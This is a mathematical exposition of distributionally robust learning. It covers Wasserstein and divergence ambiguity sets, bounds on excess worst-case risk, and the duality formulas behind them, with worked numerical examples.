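# Bounding excess worst-case risk: estimation error, approximation error and the cost of the ambiguity set

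## Worst-case risk, ambiguity sets and function classes

Distributionally robust learning trains a predictive model to do well under every probability distribution close to the one that produced its training data. The learner fixes a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, which is usually a ball around the training distribution. It then scores each candidate model by its worst-case risk, the largest expected loss over that set. With only a finite sample, the learner generally won't find the model with the smallest worst-case risk. The excess worst-case risk is the amount by which the chosen model's worst-case risk exceeds that minimum. Statisticians try to bound this excess in advance, using the sample size, the radius of the ball and the kind of model.

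The approach comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They place it between stochastic programming, which minimises expected loss under one distribution assumed to be known, and robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and minimises the loss from the worst single outcome. Early ambiguity sets, like Scarf's, contained every distribution with the given moments, including implausible ones that plenty of data would rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to balls around a reference distribution, with a radius that can shrink to zero as data accumulate.

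### Learning from one distribution

A regression problem has an input X, which is a vector of d numbers, and a response Y, which is a single number. The usual model is Y = f₀(X) + ε, where f₀ is an unknown function and ε is noise that averages to zero at every input. P denotes the joint distribution of the pair Z = (X, Y). A loss function ℓ turns a prediction error into a penalty, for instance the squared error u² or the absolute error |u|. The ordinary risk of a function f is its expected loss under P:

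R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X) − Y)].

Many papers call this the natural risk. The learner cannot compute it because P is unknown, but does have n independent draws from P. The empirical distribution P_n gives each draw the weight 1/n. Replacing P with P_n gives the empirical risk R_n(f), the average loss on the sample. Empirical risk minimisation picks the function with the smallest empirical risk from a hypothesis class F, the set of functions the learner considers.

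All of this assumes that P will also generate the data the model is later applied to. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases in which this assumption fails.

In the first, the sample contains Y + g(X) instead of Y, where g is unknown but small, with E|g(X)| ≤ δ. For example, if a thermometer reads 0.2 degrees too high over half of its range, and half the readings fall there, the average shift is 0.1 degrees. Least squares on such data converges to f₀ + g, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong function. Every observation may be slightly off, whereas in Peter Huber's older contamination model a small fraction of the observations may be arbitrarily bad.

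In the second case, the sample is clean, but the model is later used on a slightly different population, with its own regression function and noise. For example, a model might be trained on street photographs from one city and used in another.

Either way the learner samples from one distribution and the model has to perform under another. If U(P) is a set of distributions that contains the second one, then the worst-case risk

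sup over Q in U(P) of R_Q(f)

is at least as large as the risk that the model will actually face. The difficulty lies in choosing U(P) large enough to be useful and small enough that the worst case is not absurd.

### Moving points and reweighting them

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats Wasserstein balls and divergence balls, which protect against different things, as the canonical ambiguity sets.

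The Wasserstein distance measures the work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and a transport plan π, which specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The distance of order p is

W_p(Q, P) = (inf over π of E_π[‖Z − Z′‖^p])^(1/p),

where Z and Z′ are the two ends of a move. At order infinity only the longest move counts, however little sand makes it. The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every Q with W_p(Q, P) ≤ δ, and R_P(f; δ) denotes the worst-case risk over that ball. At δ = 0 the ball contains only P, and R_P(f; 0) is the ordinary risk.

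For a fixed radius, the ball shrinks as the order p grows, so p = 1 is the most cautious choice. If a distribution puts equal weight on 100 points and only one of them moves, a radius of 0.1 allows that point to move 10 units when p = 1, one unit when p = 2, and 0.1 units when p = ∞.

Shifting the responses moves each point (X, Y) to (X, Y + g(X)), an average distance of E|g(X)|, so the contaminated distribution lies within W_1 distance δ of the clean one. Because W_1 is symmetric, the clean distribution also lies in the ball of radius δ around the contaminated distribution, from which the learner samples.

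A divergence ball leaves every point where it is and changes only how often it occurs. Let t(z) be the factor by which Q multiplies the weight that P gives to z. The Cressie–Read divergence of order k > 1 is

D_k(Q‖P) = E_P[f_k(t(Z))], with f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

The function f_k is zero at t = 1 and rises on both sides. At k = 2 it equals (t − 1)²/2, which gives half the usual chi-square divergence. Kuhn and colleagues omit the factor of 1/2, so a radius ρ here corresponds to 2ρ there. As k falls towards 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D_k(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, and R_P(f; ρ) is the worst-case risk over this ball.

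Suppose a classifier errs on 10 per cent of cases under P, and Q doubles the weight of those cases to 20 per cent and reduces the weight of the rest from 90 to 80 per cent. The order-2 divergence of Q from P is ½(0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × (1/9)²), or about 0.056. A ball of that radius around P contains Q, so the classifier's worst-case error is at least 20 per cent.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, note that a divergence ball is limited to distributions Q that give probability zero to every event with probability zero under P. If Y equals f₀(X) with no noise, then raising every response by 0.01 gives a distribution within Wasserstein distance 0.01 of P that lies outside every divergence ball. Conversely, doubling a group from 10 to 20 per cent of the population is a small change in divergence,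 but if that group sits 5 units away from everyone else, a tenth of the mass has to travel 5 units and the W_1 distance is 0.5. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits measurement error, and a divergence ball suits a changed mix of familiar cases. Either could suit the slightly different test population, depending on how it differs.

The contrast is starker when the ball is centered at the empirical distribution P_n. Since P_n puts all its weight on the n sample points, a divergence ball around it contains only reweightings of the sample, and so never contains a continuous P, whatever the radius. A Wasserstein ball around P_n can contain P, and some guarantees depend on this.

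### Adversarial risk as a special case

Much work on the robustness of neural networks uses a threat model without any talk of distributions. An adversary sees the model and a data point, and may then shift the input by a bounded amount to make the loss as large as possible. The adversarial risk is

E_P[sup over x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ δ of ℓ(f(x′) − Y)].

The adversarial risk equals the worst-case risk over the Wasserstein ball of order infinity and radius δ around P, provided that the underlying distance between points with different responses is infinite. Suppose the adversary moves each input to the point within δ where the loss is highest. The moved points form a distribution that lies in the ball, because no point has moved further than δ, and its ordinary risk is the adversarial risk. Conversely, every distribution in the ball arises from P by moves of at most δ, and no such move can raise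 the loss above the maximum that the adversary already attains within δ of the original point.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, proved a version of the equality for bounded data when the loss and the function are both continuous. They let the distribution of the inputs given each response value move by at most δ in W_∞ and keep the distribution of responses fixed. Continuity guarantees a measurable rule for choosing the worst place to move each point. Without such a rule, the moved points might not have a distribution. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) contains the corresponding result for classifiers, with the probability of a wrong label as the risk.

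*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that an adversary who may perturb the distribution within a W_p ball is more powerful than one who shifts data points with the same budget. With the 100 points above, the order-infinity adversary can move every point by 0.1. The order-1 adversary can do the same, or use the whole budget to move one point 10 units. Bounds for adversarial risk therefore do not carry over to Wasserstein balls in general. Liu and colleagues add that those bounds cover changes to the inputs only, while a general Wasserstein ball also lets the responses change.

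### The robust empirical minimiser and its excess

The learner cannot minimise R_P(f; δ) without knowing P, and so uses the ball around P_n instead. Let R_n(f; δ) be the worst-case risk over that ball. The robust empirical minimiser is

f̂ = the function in F_n with the smallest R_n(f; δ).

The subscript in F_n means that the hypothesis class may grow with the sample, as when a learner trains a wider network on more data. R_n(f; δ) still involves infinitely many distributions, but a duality theorem reduces it to an average over the sample and a search over one or two numbers. For a divergence ball, ρ replaces δ throughout.

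The excess worst-case risk compares f̂ with the best function in some comparison class C:

R_P(f̂; δ) − inf over f in C of R_P(f; δ).

Both terms use the true P, so the excess describes future performance, not fit to the sample. If f̂ has worst-case risk 0.43 and the best function in C has 0.40, the excess is 0.03. The worst-case risk can be large even when the excess is small, because with heavy noise or a wide ball even the best function in C may do badly.

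A bound on excess worst-case risk is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison class C. Aigner-Horev and colleagues take C to be the hypothesis class itself, so the excess reflects only the finite sample, and a class of two useless classifiers can achieve an excess of zero. Liu and colleagues take C to be the union of F_n and a class of smooth functions. Their excess is also never negative, since f̂ belongs to F_n, but it includes an approximation error when F_n is too limited to approximate a smooth target well. Their decomposition also contains an estimation error, which comes from the finite sample, and a term for the ambiguity set.

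### From one function to a whole class

If a function is fixed in advance, its average loss on the sample approaches its expected loss as n grows, by the law of large numbers. This does not apply directly to f̂, because the learner picks f̂ for doing well on this particular sample, and it may do well partly by luck.

If 1,000 classifiers each assign one of two labels by tossing a fair coin, every classifier has an ordinary error of one half. In a sample of ten cases, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62 per cent, and empirical risk minimisation would then select such a classifier. The empirical error is an unbiased estimate for any single classifier fixed in advance, but here it is nearly useless for the one selected because its empirical error was lowest.

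The remedy is to control every function at once. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap in the class,

sup over f in F of |R_P(f) − R_n(f)|,

is small, and the robust version puts R_P(f; δ) and R_n(f; δ) in place of the two ordinary risks. If the largest gap is small, the gap at f̂ is small too, however the learner arrived at f̂.

With finitely many functions this is cheap. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the standard result: for losses between 0 and 1, the largest gap is at most

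√((log|F| + log(2/η)) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − η. For n = 1,000 and η = 0.05 this gives 0.043 for a single function and 0.094 for a million functions. Going from one function to a million little more than doubles the bound, because the size of the class enters only through its logarithm. For an infinite class the formula gives infinity, and the derivation needs some other measure of size.

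### Smoothness and size of function classes

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It is 3 for f(x) = 3x. With two inputs, it depends on how one measures distance. Both papers by Liu and colleagues use the larger of the two coordinate changes, which gives f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ a Lipschitz constant of 2. The absolute loss |u| has constant 1. The squared loss has no finite constant on the whole line because its slope grows without limit, so it needs separate treatment.

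A norm-constrained network is a neural network whose weights are restricted to limit its Lipschitz constant. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero; the last layer only multiplies. Liu and colleagues (2023, 2025) take the norm of each layer's weights, replace any hidden-layer norm below 1 with 1, and require the product of the norms to be at most K. This ensures that the network's Lipschitz constant is also at most K. For example, the network 3·max(2x, 0) has a product of 6, which is also its slope for positive x.

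The target functions form a Hölder class with smoothness α = r + β, where r is a whole number and 0 < β ≤ 1. The class H^α contains the functions of d inputs whose values and derivatives up to order r are at most 1 in absolute value, and whose derivatives of order r differ between any two points by at most the β-th power of the distance between them. For α = 1, these are the functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most 1. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function |x| belongs to H^1 but to no class with larger α, because its slope jumps at zero. The sine function belongs to H^α for every whole number α. A larger α means a smoother target, which a network can approximate more easily.

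Covering numbers extend the finite-class argument to infinite classes. The covering number at scale u is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within distance u of one of them. The lines f(x) = ax, for x between 0 and 1 and a between −1 and 1, are an example. If the distance between two lines is their largest vertical gap, ten lines with slopes −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9 cover the class at scale 0.1. For a box of q parameters, each between −B and B, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives the bound ⌈B/u⌉^q, where the brackets mean rounding up. With B = 1, u = 0.1 and ten parameters, this bound is 10 billion. Excess-risk bounds use the logarithm of the covering number, which is at most about 23 here.

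Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach to each sample point Z_i a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and define

Rad_n(F) = E[sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)].

A class with one function scores zero, because the signs cancel on average. A class with the two constant functions +1 and −1 scores about 0.08 at n = 100, because we can choose the constant that matches the majority sign. A class that can produce every pattern of signs on the sample scores 1. It fits noise perfectly, so a good fit to real data is no evidence of learning.

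A class of two-label classifiers also has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, v, which is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Classifiers that label an interval of the line 1 and everything else 0 have v = 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot give the outer two of three points a 1 and the middle one a 0. Half-spaces in d dimensions have v = d + 1. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to v, since the classifiers that output 1 where sin(wx) ≥ 0 have a single parameter w and an infinite VC dimension.

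A class can have a finite VC dimension but an infinite covering number when distance is measured by the largest vertical gap between two functions. Interval classifiers have VC dimension 2, but any two different ones differ by 1 at some point, so no function lies within 0.4 of both. Covering the class at scale 0.4 therefore takes infinitely many functions. Aigner-Horev and colleagues point out that earlier bounds for divergence balls relied on covering numbers of this kind and so gave no guarantee for VC classes in general.

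### Notation

Papers in this literature use the same letters for different things. Liu and colleagues write k for the order of the Wasserstein distance, Aigner-Horev and colleagues write d for the VC dimension and δ for the probability of failure, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* uses m for the sample size. The table gives each symbol one meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P, P_n | training distribution; empirical distribution of n draws from it |
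| R_P(f), R_n(f) | ordinary risk; empirical risk |
| R_P(f; δ), R_n(f; δ) | worst-case risk over a ball around P; over a ball around P_n |
| δ, p | radius and order of a Wasserstein ball |
| ρ, k | radius and order of a Cressie–Read divergence ball |
| F, F_n | hypothesis class; hypothesis class that grows with n |
| f̂ | robust empirical minimiser |
| H^α, α | Hölder class and its smoothness |
| d | number of inputs |
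| v | VC dimension |
| K | cap on the weight norms, and so on the Lipschitz constant, of a network |
| u | scale of a covering number |
| η | probability that a bound fails |

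## Splitting the excess worst-case risk into parts

By simple algebra, the excess worst-case risk is at most the gaps that uniform convergence controls plus a remainder that does not depend on the sample.

### The derivation

Let f* be the target, the function with the smallest worst-case risk in some class of smooth functions, and let h be any competitor in F_n. Liu and colleagues add and subtract the empirical worst-case risks of f̂ and h, along with the population worst-case risk of h:

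R_P(f̂; δ) − R_P(f*; δ)
= [R_P(f̂; δ) − R_n(f̂; δ)]
+ [R_n(f̂; δ) − R_n(h; δ)]
+ [R_n(h; δ) − R_P(h; δ)]
+ [R_P(h; δ) − R_P(f*; δ)].

The added terms cancel, so this is an identity as long as all the risks are finite. With squared loss and a Wasserstein ball of order 1, the worst-case risk is infinite. An adversary can move the responses of a fraction q of the mass by a distance δ/q. This uses up the budget δ and raises the expected loss by roughly δ²/q, which grows without limit as q shrinks. Liu and colleagues therefore require an order of at least 2 for squared loss.

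The bracket R_n(f̂; δ) − R_n(h; δ) is never positive, because f̂ minimises the empirical worst-case risk over F_n and h belongs to F_n, so dropping it cannot lower the right-hand side. This step assumes that f̂ is an exact minimiser and that training used the same radius δ as the excess risk.

Two of the brackets compare P with P_n, one at f̂ and one at h. Both functions belong to F_n, so neither bracket can exceed the largest gap in the class,

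G_n = sup over f in F_n of |R_P(f; δ) − R_n(f; δ)|.

The last bracket does not involve the sample. Since h was arbitrary, we may choose the function in F_n with the smallest worst-case risk, or one within a tiny margin of the infimum if no function attains it. The result is

R_P(f̂; δ) − R_P(f*; δ) ≤ 2G_n + A_n, with A_n = inf over f in F_n of R_P(f; δ) − R_P(f*; δ).

Here 2G_n is the estimation error and A_n the approximation error. The inequality holds for every sample, not just on average. The derivation uses neither the independence of the draws nor the shape of the ball, so it also works for divergence balls, with ρ in place of δ. Independence is needed only to bound G_n, and the two kinds of ball require different tools for that bound.

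In their earlier paper on adversarial risk, Liu and colleagues compared f̂ with f* directly, without an intermediate competitor. The sample bracket is then R_n(f̂; δ) − R_n(f*; δ), with adversarial risks in place of the Wasserstein ones. They could not drop this bracket, because f* lies outside the network class and may fit the sample better than any network. Their bound also has an extra term of order n^(−min(1/2, α/d)), the usual size of a uniform deviation over the Hölder class. Using a competitor inside F_n avoids this extra term.

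### An example with three functions

Suppose F_n contains only three functions, with the invented risks below, and the target f* has a worst-case risk of 0.36.

| Function | R_P(f; δ) | R_n(f; δ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| f₂ | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| f₃ | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The learner has access only to the R_n column and picks f₂, whose excess over the target is 0.46 − 0.36 = 0.10. With f₁ as the competitor, the four bracketed terms are 0.05, −0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, which sum to 0.10.

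The largest gap is 0.05 and the approximation error is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, so the bound is 2 × 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.14. This is 0.04 too high, half from dropping the −0.02 and half from using the largest gap, 0.05, for f₁ instead of its own gap, 0.03. With f₃ as the competitor, the last bracket would be 0.24 and the bound 0.34, which is why the derivation ends by choosing the best h.

### Which functions to compare with

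If the comparison class is F_n itself, the approximation error is zero and the bound is 2G_n. In the example, the excess of f₂ is then 0.06.

If the comparison class is the Hölder class H^α, the excess can be negative, because a network may have a lower worst-case risk than every function in H^α. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Y = 3X without noise, and the loss is the absolute error. No function in H^α takes values above 1, so each has an average error of at least 2/3 under P, and a worst-case risk at least that large. The network 3·max(x, 0) makes no error under P. Moving a data point by a distance t raises its loss by at most 4t, so over a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.1 the network's worst-case risk is at most 0.4. Its excess over the Hölder class is therefore at most about −0.27.

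A negative excess is valid, but it makes zero a poor reference point. If the target in the table had a risk of 0.50, f₂ would have an excess of −0.04 and would appear better than optimal, although the risk of f₁ is 0.06 lower.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing f̂ with the union of H^α and F_n. The smallest risk in the union is the smaller of the two minima, so the excess over the union is the larger of the two separate excesses. The excess over F_n is at most 2G_n, and the excess over H^α at most 2G_n + A_n. Together they give

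excess over the union ≤ 2G_n + max(A_n, 0).

For orders above 1, Liu and colleagues write this step without the maximum, and the step can then fail when A_n is negative. Their final theorem still holds because they later replace A_n with a nonnegative upper bound.

The most demanding choice is the class of all measurable functions, which in practice means all functions. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures approximation error against this benchmark for ordinary risk. With squared loss, the best function in this class is the true regression function f₀. If f₀ is smooth, networks can approximate it, and the approximation error can be bounded.

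### Why the target may differ from the true regression function

Under worst-case risk, it is not clear what the best function of any kind looks like, even for squared loss. Liu and colleagues can only bound its risk from below. Whatever function the learner chooses, its worst-case risk is at least

sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[(Y − E_Q[Y|X])²],

the largest noise variance that any distribution in the ball can have. This suggests that the adversary looks for a nearby distribution whose responses are hard to predict from the inputs. When the bound is exact remains an open question.

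We therefore cannot assume that the minimiser is f₀ and that f₀ is smooth, so Liu and colleagues define the target as the minimiser of worst-case risk within H^α. This makes the target smooth, so networks can approximate it whatever it turns out to be. However, the excess then does not include the gap in worst-case risk between the best smooth function and the best function overall.

A linear example shows how far the target can move from f₀. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X + ε, where the noise also has variance 1. The learner considers lines f(x) = bx under squared loss, and the adversary may move inputs but not responses, within a Wasserstein ball of order 2. Liu and colleagues quote a known formula for this case. The worst-case risk is

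(√R_P(f) + δ|b|)², with R_P(f) = (1 − b)² + 1.

At δ = 0.6, the true slope b = 1 has a worst-case risk of (1 + 0.6)² = 2.56. The worst-case risk is lowest at b = 0.25, where it is (1.25 + 0.15)² = 1.96. With a flatter line, a shift in the input changes the prediction less, and here that outweighs the rise in ordinary risk from 1 to about 1.56.

With δ fixed at 0.6, more data brings the learned slope closer to 0.25, not to 1, so a small excess worst-case risk is no evidence that f̂ is close to f₀. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimator converges to f₀ under squared loss, but only if the radius shrinks fast enough as the sample grows.

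### When training stops early

Suppose training returns some other function f̃ in F_n instead of the exact minimiser f̂. The optimisation error is the amount by which f̃ misses the minimum on the sample:

ω = R_n(f̃; δ) − R_n(f̂; δ).

The only change to the derivation is that the bracket we dropped is now at most ω instead of at most zero, so the bound becomes 2G_n + A_n + ω. If training in the example stops at f₃, then ω = 0.56 − 0.41 = 0.15. The bound is 0.29, and the actual excess is 0.24.

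Robust training has a second source of optimisation error, because evaluating R_n(f; δ) requires a search for the worst distribution. If an imperfect search understates the worst-case risk by up to τ, a learner that minimises the understated objective exactly can still have an ω as large as τ. Liu and colleagues, in their experiments, approximate the worst shift of the inputs by an iterative method and then shift the responses along the gradient. Their theorems assume an exact minimiser, so the bound must include the extra ω when it is applied to the networks they trained.

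The size of ω is hard to determine because the true minimum is unknown. Since the loss is never negative, ω is at most the final training objective R_n(f̃; δ), but with noisy data this may be a very loose limit. A small gradient is not enough either. Jiao and colleagues point out that the empirical risk of a neural network is generally non-convex in its weights, so training can settle at a point far above the minimum. For very wide networks with squared loss and suitable initialisation, they cite results under which

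squared length of the gradient ≥ 2c × optimisation error,

for some constant c > 0. With c = 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.1, the optimisation error would be at most 0.01. These results concern ordinary risk, and many analyses simply set the optimisation error to zero.

The trained function f̃ does not always have to minimize the sample risk. The dropped bracket compares f̃ with h, so f̃ only has to do as well as h on the sample. In the example, a training run that reaches 0.43, the sample risk of f₁, satisfies the original bound of 0.14 even though the minimum is 0.41. Jiao and colleagues describe analyses that use this idea by constructing a network that approximates the target well, then showing that gradient descent on a particular architecture does nearly as well as that network on the sample. These results are also for ordinary risk.

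### A split that can give faster rates

Jiao and colleagues call a bound of the form 2G_n + A_n symmetric because G_n measures gaps in both directions. G_n is the largest gap over all of F_n, including functions so poor that training would hardly ever select them. Jiao and colleagues' asymmetric split discounts such functions.

Let R* be the smallest ordinary risk in the comparison class. For ordinary risk,

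R_P(f̂) − R* = [R_P(f̂) + R* − 2R_n(f̂)] + 2[R_n(f̂) − R*].

Since f̂ minimises the empirical risk, R_n(f̂) ≤ R_n(h) for every fixed h in F_n, and R_n(h) equals R_P(h) on average over samples. The second term is therefore at most twice the approximation error on average. The first is at most the supremum over f in F_n of

2[R_P(f) − R_n(f)] − [R_P(f) − R*],

which is twice the gap minus the excess of f. A function with a large excess now affects the bound only if its gap is large too.

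The gain depends on how gaps grow with the excess. Suppose that the gap of a function with excess e differs from the gap of the best function by at most √(ce/n), where c measures the size of the class. The gap of the best function averages to zero, which leaves at most 2√(ce/n) − e. This is never more than c/n. With c = 100 and n = 10,000, the estimation term is 0.01. If some functions in the class have an excess of 1, the same assumption allows gaps of 0.1, and the symmetric split counts them twice, giving 0.2.

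Jiao and colleagues stress that this improvement requires conditions on the variance of the losses and the complexity of the class. For regression with bounded noise, it gives a squared error of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The asymmetric split also doubles the approximation and optimisation errors, so it helps only when estimation error is the larger problem.

The survey states the asymmetric inequality for ordinary risk, where the empirical risk of a fixed function is unbiased. The empirical worst-case risk is biased, but its average is at most R_P(h; δ), because the one or two numbers in the dual form of R_n(h; δ) are chosen to minimize it on the sample. The argument needs only this upper bound on the average, so the asymmetric inequality also holds for worst-case risk. For the same reason, the factor 2 in the symmetric bound drops to 1 if one only bounds the average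 excess.

The faster rate is harder to prove for worst-case risk. Under ordinary squared loss, the excess of f over f₀ is the mean squared distance between the two functions, so a small excess means that their predictions, and hence their losses, are close. Worst-case risk has no such identity, and the gap of the best function no longer averages to zero. Liu and colleagues use the symmetric split throughout, even for squared loss.

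An inequality that holds on average can fail on a single sample. In the three-function example, with R* = 0.36, the supremum is 0, attained at f₂, and twice the approximation error is 0.08. The asymmetric bound would therefore be 0.08, below the actual excess of 0.10. The symmetric bound, which holds for every sample, is 0.14 here.

### Three different costs of ambiguity

The bound 2G_n + A_n has no separate term for the ambiguity set because the radius is already part of every risk in it. Published bounds often include such a term, but it could refer to at least three different quantities. A small example distinguishes them. It ignores the inputs, and Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability under P. The function always predicts 0, the loss is absolute, and the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.1.

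The gap between worst-case and ordinary risk is R_P(f; δ) − R_P(f). Here the ordinary risk is 0.5, and the adversary can raise the responses by 0.1 on average, so the worst-case risk is 0.6 and the gap is 0.1. More data does not reduce this gap. The explicit ambiguity term in the bound of Liu and colleagues comes from it, because they replace the worst-case risks in G_n and A_n with ordinary risks, and each replacement adds to the bound.

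The distance between the centres of the two balls, W_p(P_n, P), comes from sampling. If 56 of 100 observations equal 1, 6 per cent of the mass has to move one unit to turn P_n into P, and the distance is 0.06. The distance tends to zero as n grows, though slowly when there are many inputs. If it is at most δ, the ball around P_n contains P, and the training objective R_n(f; δ) is at least as large as the ordinary risk R_P(f). The decomposition also holds when the distance exceeds δ.

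The distance from the ball to the deployment distribution depends on where people apply the model. Suppose 75 per cent of the responses there equal 1. That distribution lies 0.25 from P and so 0.15 outside the ball. The function's risk is 0.75, which exceeds the worst-case risk of 0.6 by the same 0.15. More data from P would not help, but a radius of 0.25 would cover the new distribution. For distributions inside the ball, Liu and colleagues show that the ordinary excess over H^α is at most the excess worst-case risk plus 4δ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

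## Rewriting the worst-case risk as an average

The estimation error 2G_n depends on the gap between two suprema over distributions, R_P(f; δ) and R_n(f; δ). Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity bound the gap between an expectation and a sample average, so they don't apply directly. Duality makes them applicable by replacing each supremum with a separate calculation at each data point.

### Duality for Wasserstein balls

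Write ℓ(z; f) for the loss ℓ(f(x) − y) at the point z = (x, y). For a multiplier γ ≥ 0, the dual loss is

φ_γ(z; f) = sup over z′ of [ℓ(z′; f) − γ‖z′ − z‖^p].

Strong duality states that, for every δ > 0,

R_P(f; δ) = inf over γ ≥ 0 of {γδ^p + E_P[φ_γ(Z; f)]}.

The supremum in φ_γ involves only one data point. The adversary may move that point anywhere, and the quantity being maximized is the loss at the new position minus γ times the p-th power of the distance moved. Leaving the point in place incurs no penalty, so φ_γ is never below the original loss. The term γδ^p is the penalty for using the whole transport budget, δ^p.

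Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give a short proof that the right-hand side is never too small. Take any Q in the ball and a transport plan that moves Z to Z′ at an average cost of at most δ^p. By the definition of φ_γ,

ℓ(Z′; f) ≤ φ_γ(Z; f) + γ‖Z′ − Z‖^p.

Averaging over the transport plan gives E_Q[ℓ(Z; f)] ≤ E_P[φ_γ(Z; f)] + γδ^p, for every γ and every Q in the ball. Minimizing the right-hand side over γ gives exactly the worst-case risk, though this is harder to prove.

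Blanchet and Murthy and, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), Gao and Kleywegt proved this independently within days of each other. Gao and Kleywegt allow any order p ≥ 1, any distribution at the centre of the ball, and any upper semicontinuous loss, which roughly means that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Blanchet and Murthy also allow transport costs that are not powers of a distance. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the theorem to several transport budgets at once. With two budgets, one could, for instance, allow larger errors in the inputs than in the responses.

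The linear example from the previous section shows how the formula works. There f(x) = bx, the loss is squared, the order is 2, and only inputs may move. Moving an input by t can raise a residual of size r to r + |b|t, so the adversary maximises (r + |b|t)² − γt². For γ > b² the maximum is r²γ/(γ − b²), and for smaller γ it is generally infinite. With b = 1, δ = 0.6 and an ordinary risk of 1, it remains to minimise

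0.36γ + γ/(γ − 1).

The minimum is at γ ≈ 2.67, where the two terms are 0.96 and 1.60. Their sum, 2.56, is the worst-case risk found earlier.

Gao and Kleywegt also show that, when the centre is P_n and a worst distribution exists, one can be formed by moving each sample point to a maximiser of the dual loss, except that the weight of a single point may be split between two places. For example, suppose a classifier labels 100 sample points correctly, and each lies 1 unit from the nearest place where it would err. With order 1 and radius 0.105, the adversary moves ten points and half the weight of an eleventh, so the worst-case error is 10.5 per cent. At the best multiplier, γ = 1, the penalty for moving a point equals the gain.

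When P_n is the centre, the expectation in the dual becomes (1/n) Σ φ_γ(Z_i; f). For fixed f and γ, this is an average of independent terms, as the standard tools require. But the best γ depends on the sample, as f̂ does. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) apply robust training to language models and criticise earlier proofs in that area for bounding the gap at a fixed multiplier and then using the bound at a multiplier chosen from the data. A valid argument has to control the dual losses for all f and all relevant γ at once.

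At order infinity there is no need for a multiplier, because the adversarial risk is already an average of pointwise suprema.

### Duality for divergence balls

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a general dual with two variables, a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and a shift s:

R_P(f; ρ) = inf over λ and s of {λρ + s + E_P[sup over t ≥ 0 of (t(ℓ(Z; f) − s) − λf_k(t))]}.

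Here t is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of one data point. The multiplier λ penalizes divergence, as γ penalizes distance. The shift s penalizes each unit of weight and comes from the constraint that the factors t average to 1. For fixed λ and s, the right-hand side again contains an ordinary expectation.

For the Cressie–Read family, Duchi and Namkoong minimise over λ explicitly, which leaves

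R_P(f; ρ) = inf over s of {s + (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · E_P[(ℓ(Z; f) − s)₊^k*]^(1/k*)},

where k* = k/(k − 1) and (a)₊ is a if a is positive and zero otherwise. Hölder's inequality explains the shape of this formula. For any reweighting t with average 1,

E_P[tℓ] = s + E_P[t(ℓ − s)] ≤ s + E_P[t^k]^(1/k) · E_P[(ℓ − s)₊^k*]^(1/k*).

Since t averages to 1, the definition of the divergence gives E_P[t^k] = 1 + k(k − 1)D_k(Q‖P), which is at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ for every Q in the ball. Equality in Hölder's inequality requires t to be proportional to (ℓ − s)₊^(k* − 1), so the worst distribution gives no weight to losses below s, and above s it gives more weight to larger losses.

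For the earlier classifier, which errs on 10 per cent of cases, with a ball of order 2 and radius 0.056, the best shift is s = −0.8. The loss then exceeds the shift by 1.8 on an error and by 0.8 on a correct case. The square root of the average squared excess is √0.9, the factor in front is √(10/9), and their product is 1. Adding the shift gives a worst-case error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, or 20 per cent, so no distribution in the ball is worse than the one that doubles the weight of the errors.

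As k falls towards 1, the exponent k* grows (it is 2 at k = 2 and 11 at k = 1.1), and the worst-case risk depends increasingly on the largest losses. Duchi and Namkoong note that the risk is finite if the loss has a finite moment of order k*. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the risk is finite only if the loss has a finite exponential moment.

To use the order-2 dual in training, Sahu and Wells sort the losses in a batch and search for the best shift s. Their printed formula omits the "1 +" from the factor, leaving √(2ε), where ε is their radius. For ε below one half, the formula's infimum is minus infinity, because when s is very negative, lowering it by one reduces the first term by one and raises the second by only about √(2ε). Duchi and Namkoong's formula does not have this problem because its factor is never below 1.

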